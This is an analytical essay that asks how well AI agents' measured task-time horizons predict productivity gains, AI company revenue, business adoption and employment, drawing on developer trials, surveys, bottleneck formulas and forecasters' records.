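AI research has many stages, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any of them can hold up the whole process. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it, catch bugs and add it to a main training run. If agents succeeded at each stage 80% of the time, they would get through all five only 33% of the time. If someone could spot each failure and give the agent a second, independent attempt, success would rise to 96% per stage and 82% overall.

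Unreliability does the most damage where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to notice. Many jobs outside software include tasks that need success rates of 98% or more, and a hospital can't give a patient the wrong dose and then try again. An AI company can discard most failed experiments and lose only some computing time, so unreliability weakens the forecast of economic impact more than the forecast of superintelligence. But some research mistakes look like successes. If a faulty evaluation makes a worse model appear better, researchers may build on that result for months before they find the error.

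## How a longer horizon becomes saved time and higher output

An agent that can complete real tasks raises output only if people give it work, and the gain can shrink at every step after that. A firm benefits from delegating a task only if the agent saves more time than people spend instructing it and checking its work. Workers must then have something useful to do with the time they save, and the firm must be able to sell the extra output. Even then, the firms that benefit may be a small part of the economy. *Position* (2026), a paper urging machine learning researchers to forecast AI's effects on labor, points out that people can save time on a task almost at once, while firms take much longer to redesign jobs and retrain workers.

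### From a horizon to time saved

Thomas Kwa writes in METR's note on limitations that converting a horizon into a speed-up would require watching people do tasks of various lengths with agents of various horizons. Observers would record how long each person spent writing instructions, waiting, checking the agent's output and writing code by hand. METR's task suite contains none of this information because its agents work alone. Kwa suggests getting it from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

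A simplified example shows why these times matter. Suppose a person spends time *c* instructing the agent and time *k* checking its work, does something else while waiting, and redoes the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the task takes *X* hours by hand and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected human time is

$$E = c + k + (1-p)X$$

Delegating saves time only if *c* + *k* is less than *pX*. For a four-hour task with 15 minutes of instructing and 30 minutes of checking, METR's formula with a *β* of 0.8 gives these results:

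| Agent's 50% horizon | Chance of success | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 2 h 45 min | 1.5x |
| 8 hours | 64% | 2 h 13 min | 1.8x |
| 40 hours | 86% | 1 h 18 min | 3.1x |
| Never fails | 100% | 45 min | 5.3x |

Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight makes the person only about a quarter faster. That gain assumes the better agent's mistakes are as easy to find as the weaker agent's. If they are subtler and checking takes an hour instead of half an hour, the expected time is 2 hours 43 minutes, almost the same as with the weaker agent, so doubling the horizon does not necessarily double automation.

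People still have to check code that passes its tests. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents had written for a popular coding benchmark.

Task length may also be a poor guide to what people can delegate outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on tasks from the labor market. When success means that the output needs no editing, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, which would reduce a 50% success rate to 43%. In METR's formula with a *β* of 0.8, the same increase reduces a 50% success rate to 14%. Averaging over many occupations and models probably explains some of the difference.

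The most direct published link between horizons and speed-ups comes from a game in which three METR researchers spent two hours pretending to have agents with a 200-hour horizon, about 17 times the real figure at the time (Kwa, 2026). They simulated two working days, recording what they and their agents did in each hour, and Kwa decided whether the agents succeeded at work that was hard to check. Most estimated that they had done one to two weeks of work, a speed-up of three to five times over their real agents. Using the lower figure, Kwa calculated that speed would rise in proportion to the horizon to the power of 0.39. At that rate, doubling the horizon would make people about 31% faster, and the horizon would have to grow nearly sixfold for them to work twice as fast.

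This is weak evidence because nobody did the work, and Kwa warns that the players may have been too optimistic. The imaginary agents also ran twice as fast as real ones, so some of the gain may have come from their speed rather than their longer horizon. The game was more informative about what would slow people down. Agents carried out ideas as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results, checking work and waiting for other people.

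Kwa sketched a future METR project that would take about 42 days but need only about eight hours of agent work, so agents twice as fast would save about four hours. People would spend the rest of the time running experiments, gathering human data and waiting for reviews, including two weeks for an AI company to comment before publication. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could shorten these delays by predicting colleagues' comments and experimental results, so that people could improve a draft before sending it out.

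### What developer studies have found

METR ran its first trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, when the best models had 50% horizons of about an hour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a profile of the nonprofit, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which issues they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning expected cuts of 38–39%. Instead, the issues took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

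That result is now out of date, but it shows that an agent can have an hour-long horizon and still slow people down. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, making them 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

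METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while agents ran, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

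A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. It estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks and 6% overall. The developer who gained most was 25% faster.

Older tools produced larger gains in other trials. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, completed a JavaScript task 55.8% faster. A trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. If the horizon mainly determined how much time people save, those weaker tools should have produced smaller gains than the agents of late 2025. The choice of tasks and people evidently matters at least as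 much as the horizon.

The choice of what to measure also matters. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on coding assistants, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity, of which a typical study used five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds in every setting. *(Im)Paired Programming*, a user study from July 2026, found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding. Measuring only the time to finish a task would miss the extra time they might later need to fix code they don't understand.

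METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings without taking AI away from anyone, by analyzing 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Anthropic's agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff spent, and the ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR considers these figures a soft upper bound because people use agents where they expect them to help, and because the model usually gave longer estimates than people did. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, which a trial that times one task at a time would not capture.

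In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

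| Study | Best 50% horizon at the time | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | about 1 hour | 0.84x speed |
| Trial, late 2025 | 2 to 5 hours | 1.04x to 1.2x speed |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | about 5 hours | 1.5x to 13x speed on work done with Claude Code |
| Survey, February to April 2026 | about 12 hours | 3x speed, 1.4x to 2x value |

These figures rise with the horizon, but those for longer horizons also rely more on estimates and self-reports, which tend to be higher than experimental results. Comparing answers within the survey avoids that problem. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. The best horizon grew about twelvefold in that year, so each doubling of the horizon came with about 13% more value, less than half of what Kwa's game implied. However, the 2025 figure relies on memory, and a forecaster could have extended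 the trend in value from the date alone, without knowing the horizon.

As of mid-November 2026, METR's list of research notes includes no newer developer trial, so there is no experimental estimate of how agents with a work-week horizon affect developers' productivity.

### Bottlenecks

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the gain. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

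$$U = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

For example, if coding is 40% of a job (*f* = 0.4) and becomes five times faster (*s* = 5), the job takes 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.47. Even instant coding would give a speed-up of only 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A longer horizon can increase *s* by making agents more reliable, or *f* by allowing them to do longer tasks. Once *s* is large, almost all further gains must come from *f*.

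The fraction *f* must refer to time spent before AI. METR's transcript study gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours in meetings and four hours coding with an agent that makes coding four times as fast. Without AI, the same work would have taken 4 + 16 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the speed-up is 2.5. But if the researcher spent half the day coding before getting the agent, the formula gives only 1.6.

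The formula also assumes that people keep doing tasks in the same proportions, but in practice they do more of whatever now takes less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then reduces a code change to one hour. The engineer's old mix of work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a gain of 67%. If the engineer still divides the day equally, the day now produces four documents and four code changes, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%. The value of the work in METR's example rises by 124%, which is between those two gains.

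This could explain why METR's respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value. In *Formal Uplift*, a more mathematical companion paper, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. It felt like doing months of work in minutes, but he had hardly built any such software before, which suggests it wasn't worth much to him. Similarly, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time saved by agents writing code for OpenAI's Codex project as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

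Kwa (2026) uses a more general formula that allows for such shifts:

$$U = \left[f\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-f)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *σ* measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. At *σ* = 0 it can't, and the formula reduces to the bottleneck formula. At *σ* = 1 it becomes *s* to the power of *f*. For a job that was 40% coding, it gives these speed-ups:

| *σ* | Coding 5 times faster | Coding 20 times faster | Instant coding |
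|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47x | 1.61x | 1.67x |
| 0.5 | 1.65x | 2.10x | 2.78x |
| 1 | 1.90x | 3.31x | no limit |
| 2 | 2.60x | 8.60x | no limit |

The choice of *σ* changes the result by less than a factor of two when agents make coding five times faster, but by more than a factor of five when they make it 20 times faster. Kwa argues from the growth in Anthropic's code output that *σ* is probably at least 0.5 for Anthropic's researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 for the tasks that make up AI research.

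Bottlenecks make modest economic effects easier to predict than extreme ones. Under the strict formula, if a forecaster knows only that AI can speed up between 30% and 50% of a job, the whole job can become at most 1.4 to 2 times faster. If the share is between 95% and 99%, the limit is 20 to 100 times. Forecasts of superintelligence depend on cases where AI can do nearly all of the research, and there a small error in the share changes the limit a lot.

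### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists often estimate the effect on total output with Hulten's theorem. Each task's contribution is approximately its share of total costs multiplied by the proportional saving on it. If a task accounts for 10% of costs and becomes 5% cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.5%. The theorem is accurate for small savings. For large ones, economists often use the logarithm of the cost reduction:

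$$\text{gain} \approx \sum_j w_j \ln\frac{c_j^{\text{before}}}{c_j^{\text{after}}}$$

where *w* is a task's initial share of costs and *c* is its cost. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that this version assumes people do 1% more of a task when its cost falls by 1%, which corresponds to *σ* = 1 in Kwa's formula.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* applied this approach to its chatbot, Claude. As METR reconstructs the calculation, people regularly used Claude for tasks that made up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and Claude cut the time those tasks took by 80%, making them five times faster. Multiplying 0.11 by ln 5 gives a gain of 17–18%. The bottleneck formula gives less than 10% from the same inputs.

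METR suspects that even a correct application of the theorem would give too high a figure, because the fivefold speed-up comes from tasks people chose to give Claude, while the 11% covers whole categories of work. Claude might write a memo from supplied documents five times faster than a person, but it may not be that much faster on every memo in an office.

The cost shares are uncertain too. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how workers in nearly all US occupations divide their time. By an earlier method, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, mainly planning treatments and keeping records, but those tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. The paper also distinguishes the share of working time from the time horizon. Someone can spend a whole week on five-minute phone calls, so knowing that an agent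 has a one-hour horizon doesn't tell us how much of that person's week the agent could take over.

### Scaling laws for productivity

Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* is the most ambitious attempt to link better models to national output. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each, plus another $15 if experts graded the work highly. Access to a model raised base pay per minute, which reflects how fast people worked, by 81.3%. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%.

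The improvement was weaker on tasks that required several steps and other software. Time on these tasks fell by 4.8% a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, compared with 10.7% on analytical tasks. This matters for METR's measure because its agents do multi-step work with tools. But Merali's participants had only a chat window, so the experiment probably understates how much agents can help with such work.

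People also failed to benefit from the better models' higher quality. On the analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 on their own, while people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. Those with the strongest models therefore made the output worse. This bottleneck is separate from a shortage of time, and longer horizons would not remove it unless people learned when to leave the output alone.

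To estimate the effect on the US economy over ten years, Merali multiplied three numbers:

$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.199$$

The first is the share of tasks that AI can affect, from earlier research, and the last is labor's share of costs. The middle number is the average productivity gain on the affected tasks. Merali starts with workers who are 1.813 times as productive as people without AI, then assumes that task time falls by 8% a year for five years, to represent the average over the decade:

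$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5} - 1 \approx 1.751$$

A gain of 175.1% means that people produce 2.75 times as much per hour, so the time per task falls by 64%. Using 64% as the cost saving in the simple version of Hulten's theorem, instead of an impossible 175%, gives about 7% rather than 20%.

The affected labor makes up 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3%, of costs. Under Kwa's formula, making that labor 2.75 times as productive raises output by 8% at *σ* = 0, 12% at *σ* = 1 and 20% at *σ* = 2. Merali's larger figure therefore holds only if the economy shifts strongly toward the work that AI speeds up.

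Nearly half of the 20% also doesn't depend on future progress, because the same multiplication gives 9% with only the 81.3% gain from the models in the experiment. Merali assumes that running the models costs little compared with wages, and that the share of affected tasks stays at 19.9% for the decade. Longer horizons could increase that share, which the calculation leaves out.

Merali's scaling laws relate productivity to a model's release date and training computation, not to its time horizon. METR measures horizons for agents with tools, so its figures would not describe the chatbots that Merali's participants used. No published study seems to have given workers agents with different measured horizons and compared how much they produced.

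Tadepalli comes closer in theory by combining METR's trend with data on how long tasks take people. Like Barak, Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of the horizon reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a constant percentage. But Tadepalli applies this only to AI research and so gives no estimate for the wider economy.

### New tasks and autonomous workers

All of these calculations start from what people did before AI. A task that nobody did has a cost share of zero, so Hulten's theorem gives it no weight, whether it produces a frivolous app or a new medicine. Merali acknowledges that the true gains could be much larger if AI speeds up research and creates new kinds of innovation. The calculations also leave out changes in wages and employment. If firms use the saved time to cut staff, output rises only once those workers find other productive work.

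The theory would also fail for fully autonomous workers, because its formulas describe how much more AI lets people produce in a fixed number of hours. If an agent needs no instructions or checking, a firm can run another copy without hiring anyone to supervise it, and the amount of human time saved no longer limits output. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. The horizon is evidence about the share. The number of autonomous workers a firm could afford would depend on the price of computing and how efficiently the agents used it, and an agent with a very long horizon can still cost more per task than a person.

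## What happened to revenue, business use and jobs as horizons grew

Nobody has randomly assigned firms agents with different horizons, so the main test of the horizon as an economic forecast is what happened as horizons grew. In November 2025, the leading model on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A year later, the best models could finish tasks that take people about a work week. That is roughly an eightfold increase, although METR changed its tasks in between.

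### Revenue

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was around $65 billion in September. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

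Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. It then grows eightfold in a year. If a company's revenue triples in that year, as OpenAI's nearly did, the ratio of the two growth rates is

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 8} \approx 0.53$$

So revenue rises by about 0.53% for each 1% rise in the horizon, or by 44% for each doubling. The answer depends on which doubling time the forecaster uses:

| Doubling time | Horizon growth in a year | Revenue growth per 1% rise in the horizon | Revenue growth per doubling |
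|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.92% | 90% |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 0.57% | 48% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 0.53% | 44% |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 0.48% | 39% |
| 89 days | 17 times | 0.39% | 31% |

Revenue triples in every row, and METR has published four of the five doubling times. There is also no reason to expect the ratio to stay constant, because Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings are much harder for AI than others. Even if revenue followed ability exactly, it would not rise by the same percentage with every doubling.

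A steady ratio can also easily arise by accident, since any two quantities that grow steadily produce one. For example, yearly installs of the note-taking program Notion through Homebrew, a tool for installing Mac software, rose tenfold between 2019 and 2026, and they would appear to track the horizon if the two were plotted together.

Causation could also run in the opposite direction. AI companies spend revenue on the computing power they use to train models with longer horizons. *Position* points out that business customers adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labor shortages or rising wages can push them to invest in it. A fast-growing firm that uses a lot of AI may therefore have been growing fast before it adopted AI.

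Periods when revenue growth changes pace would provide better evidence, and OpenAI's latest figures allow a small test. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Revenue that triples in a year should grow by 20% in two months. METR's latest doubling time shows no sign of a similar pause in horizon growth. However, two months is a short time, and OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

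Comparing two companies at the same moment would rule out the date as an explanation, but OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. Anthropic, whose models had the longest measured horizons in early 2026, counts sales through partners in full. Its annualized revenue in September was $65 billion, compared with $50 billion for OpenAI. Axios explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had used the same method as Anthropic. By that method, OpenAI was slightly ahead.

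### Business and worker use

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share therefore grew by 42% in under 11 months, or by 14% per doubling of the horizon if the horizon doubled every four months.

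Older figures are not comparable with current ones, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that the wording changed again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. The question now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A quarter of American businesses may soon report using superintelligence because of this wording, which would not be evidence that superintelligence exists.

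Business use of AI does not seem to have grown faster when the horizon did. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in a year under the old survey question. Under the new question, growth works out at about 49% a year. The change of wording makes this a rough comparison, but it does not support the idea that firms adopt AI faster when the horizon doubles faster.

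Firms' own plans have predicted adoption well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a longer version of the Census survey and found that firms expected use to rise from 18% in the winter of 2025–26 to 22% within six months. A straight line between the November and October figures passes 22% in early June, almost exactly when firms expected. To be useful for forecasting adoption, METR's chart would have to predict it better than firms' stated plans do.

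Differences in AI use between industries give more support to the horizon as a predictor of economic impact. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a rate above 60% for computing and publishing firms, whose work is closest to METR's tasks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports about 14% for retail. But in health care, which has little in common with METR's tasks, AI use rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in the same 11 months, faster than in businesses as a whole.

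Other surveys give much higher rates because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of them. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, though Ramp's customers may not be typical. In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function. Over a third of respondents worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census figure covers many more small firms, which have lower rates. The rate is 23.3% among firms with one to four employees and 40.7% among those with at least 250.

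Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Agents that can complete week-long tasks make little difference to firms that use AI for only an hour or two a week.

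### Profits and productivity

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same share as before, even though horizons had grown. The survey question doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it could have grown at companies that already reported one.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey dates from early 2026 or before, so it doesn't reflect the effects of agents released since then.

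An effect this small is hard to detect in official productivity statistics, which divide total output by total hours worked and don't measure AI's contribution separately. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, and quarterly productivity growth often moves by more than that for unrelated reasons. The output figures may also be slightly too low, based on Epoch AI's estimate. Todd's statement that large effects on GDP have not appeared is consistent with a small effect.

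Working hours can also rise with output. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites an analysis by the workplace software company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI work 90 minutes a day longer than those who don't. Busy people may be more likely to use AI. But if AI lengthens the working day, some of the extra output will come from longer hours rather than higher productivity.

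### Software vendors

Longer horizons should threaten software companies early, because customers with good enough agents could build programs instead of buying them. *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 study of coding agents and software vendors, looked for signs that this had begun.

The study finds that the 50% horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023. If this trend continues, the horizon will reach one work week around December 2026 and one work month around September 2027. The slower trend since 2019 puts those dates at November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the work-month date falls between September 2028 and August 2030, depending on the trend. The study calls these dates "an extrapolation, not a forecast", because turning a finished task into a product still requires someone to check the software, connect it to other systems, move the data and fix it when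 it breaks.

Such extrapolations have done badly even at predicting the horizon itself. When the study fitted a trend only to models released before February 2025, the trend underestimated the horizons of all eight later leading models, typically by a factor of 3.6.

People are producing more software. Developers uploaded code to GitHub, the main website for sharing it, 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Yearly growth in new packages for the programming language Rust rose from 19% to 123% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. This is the clearest acceleration in the economic record, although it began at different times in different programming languages and the package data can't show that agents caused it.

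Software purchases have barely responded to longer horizons. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. National accounts value in-house software by developers' pay, so measured investment would not rise if a team built twice as much for the same pay. Installs of the commercial programs the study tracked also kept rising.

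Surveys give limited evidence that some organizations are building software instead of buying it. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. In a survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, 18.6% of the 13,338 respondents who build in-house software said they were replacing a paid vendor. Neither survey shows how much money vendors lost or whether the replacements worked.

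Developers can use AI agents to write a lot of code before the software is ready to use. In 12 days, the Craft suite's developers and their agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code for 12 programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. According to the project's own plans, the typical program is 50% ready for real work.

The study proposes two further checks. The share of in-house builders replacing vendors should be above 18.6% by 2028, and vendors should be under pressure on prices, subscriptions or revenue by 2031. According to the study, its warning is wrong in its strong form if agents keep improving and these measures stay flat. Few other users of METR's chart have said in advance which economic results would count against their claims.

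### Total employment

The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers:

| Survey period | Increased | Decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Between these surveys, the best model's horizon grew 80-fold, from about four minutes (GPT-4) to more than five hours, while the share of businesses reporting any change in employment fell.

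Layoffs don't follow the horizon either. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In October, when the horizon was close to its longest, the figure was 1,200, about a quarter of the average. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, notes that the bank has not shown how it counts them. Companies can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman compares the layoffs with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers, which come from spending on AI rather than from the tasks it can perform.

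The effect on jobs could come later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. If that pattern holds, the timing of layoffs will depend more on when the next recession comes than on when AI reaches any particular horizon. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects another year of little hiring or firing.

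Job cuts may also depend on how firms use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report lower employment if they used AI across more functions or invested more in it for their operations. After accounting for this, they found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and job cuts. Longer horizons might encourage firms to use AI more deeply, but job losses were associated with how deeply firms already used it.

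### Young workers and junior developers

The evidence of job losses is strongest for people starting their careers. In August 2026 Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal. Goldman strategist Sarah Dong found that unemployment among young tech workers had risen above the rate for tech workers as a whole. She also sees weakness in marketing, graphic design and customer service.

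Economists who doubt that AI is affecting employment much can cite the Census answers, in which nearly all firms report no change and the rest divide about evenly between gains and losses. Tabarrok sums up these answers as "So Far, So Good". The Census answers and the Stanford estimate could both be right, because a firm that hires fewer graduates and keeps more of its experienced staff would report no change in total employment.

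The timing is a more serious reason to doubt that AI is to blame, at least for software developers. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that an index of their job postings on the hiring website Indeed fell from 233.9 in February 2022 to 142.5 by the time ChatGPT came out that November, and was at 78.3 in October 2026. So almost 60% of the fall came before ChatGPT. Since January 2025, when the best horizon was at most about an hour, postings have risen 16%. Employment at software publishers was 652,900 in August 2026, only 1.7% below its peak in November 2022. Changes in interest rates, hiring and the tax treatment of software development could explain the earlier fall.

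These figures cover developers of all ages, and the same study cites other job-posting data that show a weaker market for junior software roles. Slow hiring is also hardest on people who don't yet have a job. This could explain part of the gap between young and older workers without any automation, though it doesn't obviously explain why young people in exposed occupations do so much worse than expected. The weakness in customer service and graphic design also makes an explanation based only on the tech industry less convincing. AI probably accounts for some of the decline among young workers, but we can't tell how much from the available figures.

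Even if AI caused all of the decline in young people's employment, the horizon would not necessarily have predicted it. Stanford's estimate separates occupations by exposure to AI, not by task length. To test the horizon, researchers would have to check whether young people's employment declined first in jobs made up of short tasks and later in jobs with longer ones.

### Whether horizon users forecast better

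In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had relied heavily on METR's chart in 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's. Most forecasters on a panel he joined in August 2025 expected the 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd's own prediction of 6 hours seems to be on track.

Todd was less accurate about revenue. His median forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, although his confidence interval included much lower figures. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The latest figures for those two companies add up to about $115 billion, or $135 billion if both count partner sales in full. By those figures, Todd's forecast was 1.7 to 2 times too high, and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Higher revenue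 in December, or counting other companies, would bring the total closer to Todd's forecast. Even so, Todd predicted the horizon unusually well but did no better on revenue than the superforecasters, whom he ranks among the worst at predicting AI progress.

AI 2027, which drew on horizons to forecast superhuman coders, made the opposite mistake and underestimated revenue. Its scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, far below Anthropic's $65 billion. Yet by the estimate Todd cites, overall AI progress has been 10–30% slower than in the scenario. This combination of slower progress and higher revenue is hard to reconcile with a tight link between the two.

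Todd correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, but so did most forecasters, including those who didn't consider horizons. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, within Todd's range.

Forecasting from the horizon is difficult partly because forecasters must first predict the horizon itself. Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. She started from the trend between 2019 and 2025, which implied a little under 20 hours, and went higher in case the recent acceleration was real. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The November figure of about a work week, on METR's new tasks, is between her two guesses.

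An increase from 24 hours to 100 hours is just over two doublings. If revenue grows 44% per doubling, a forecaster who followed Cotra would have more than doubled their revenue forecast in those seven weeks without any news about revenue.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful at these lengths because, like Barak, she thinks people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. If agents can do the same, their economic value could grow a lot even if the length of task a single agent can finish hardly changes. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a team would need instead.

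Forecasters can sometimes predict AI capabilities well a year ahead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But good forecasts of capabilities have not yet led to noticeably better forecasts of revenue or jobs.

### Which outcomes moved with the horizon

Assuming a doubling every four months throughout, the record can be put on one scale:

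| Outcome | Period | Total change | Change per doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | almost 3 times | up about 44% |
| US businesses using AI | November 2025 to October 2026 | up 42% | up 14% |
| US job postings for developers | January 2025 to October 2026 | up 16% | up 3% |
| Employment at US software publishers | November 2022 to August 2026 | down 1.7% | down about 0.15% |

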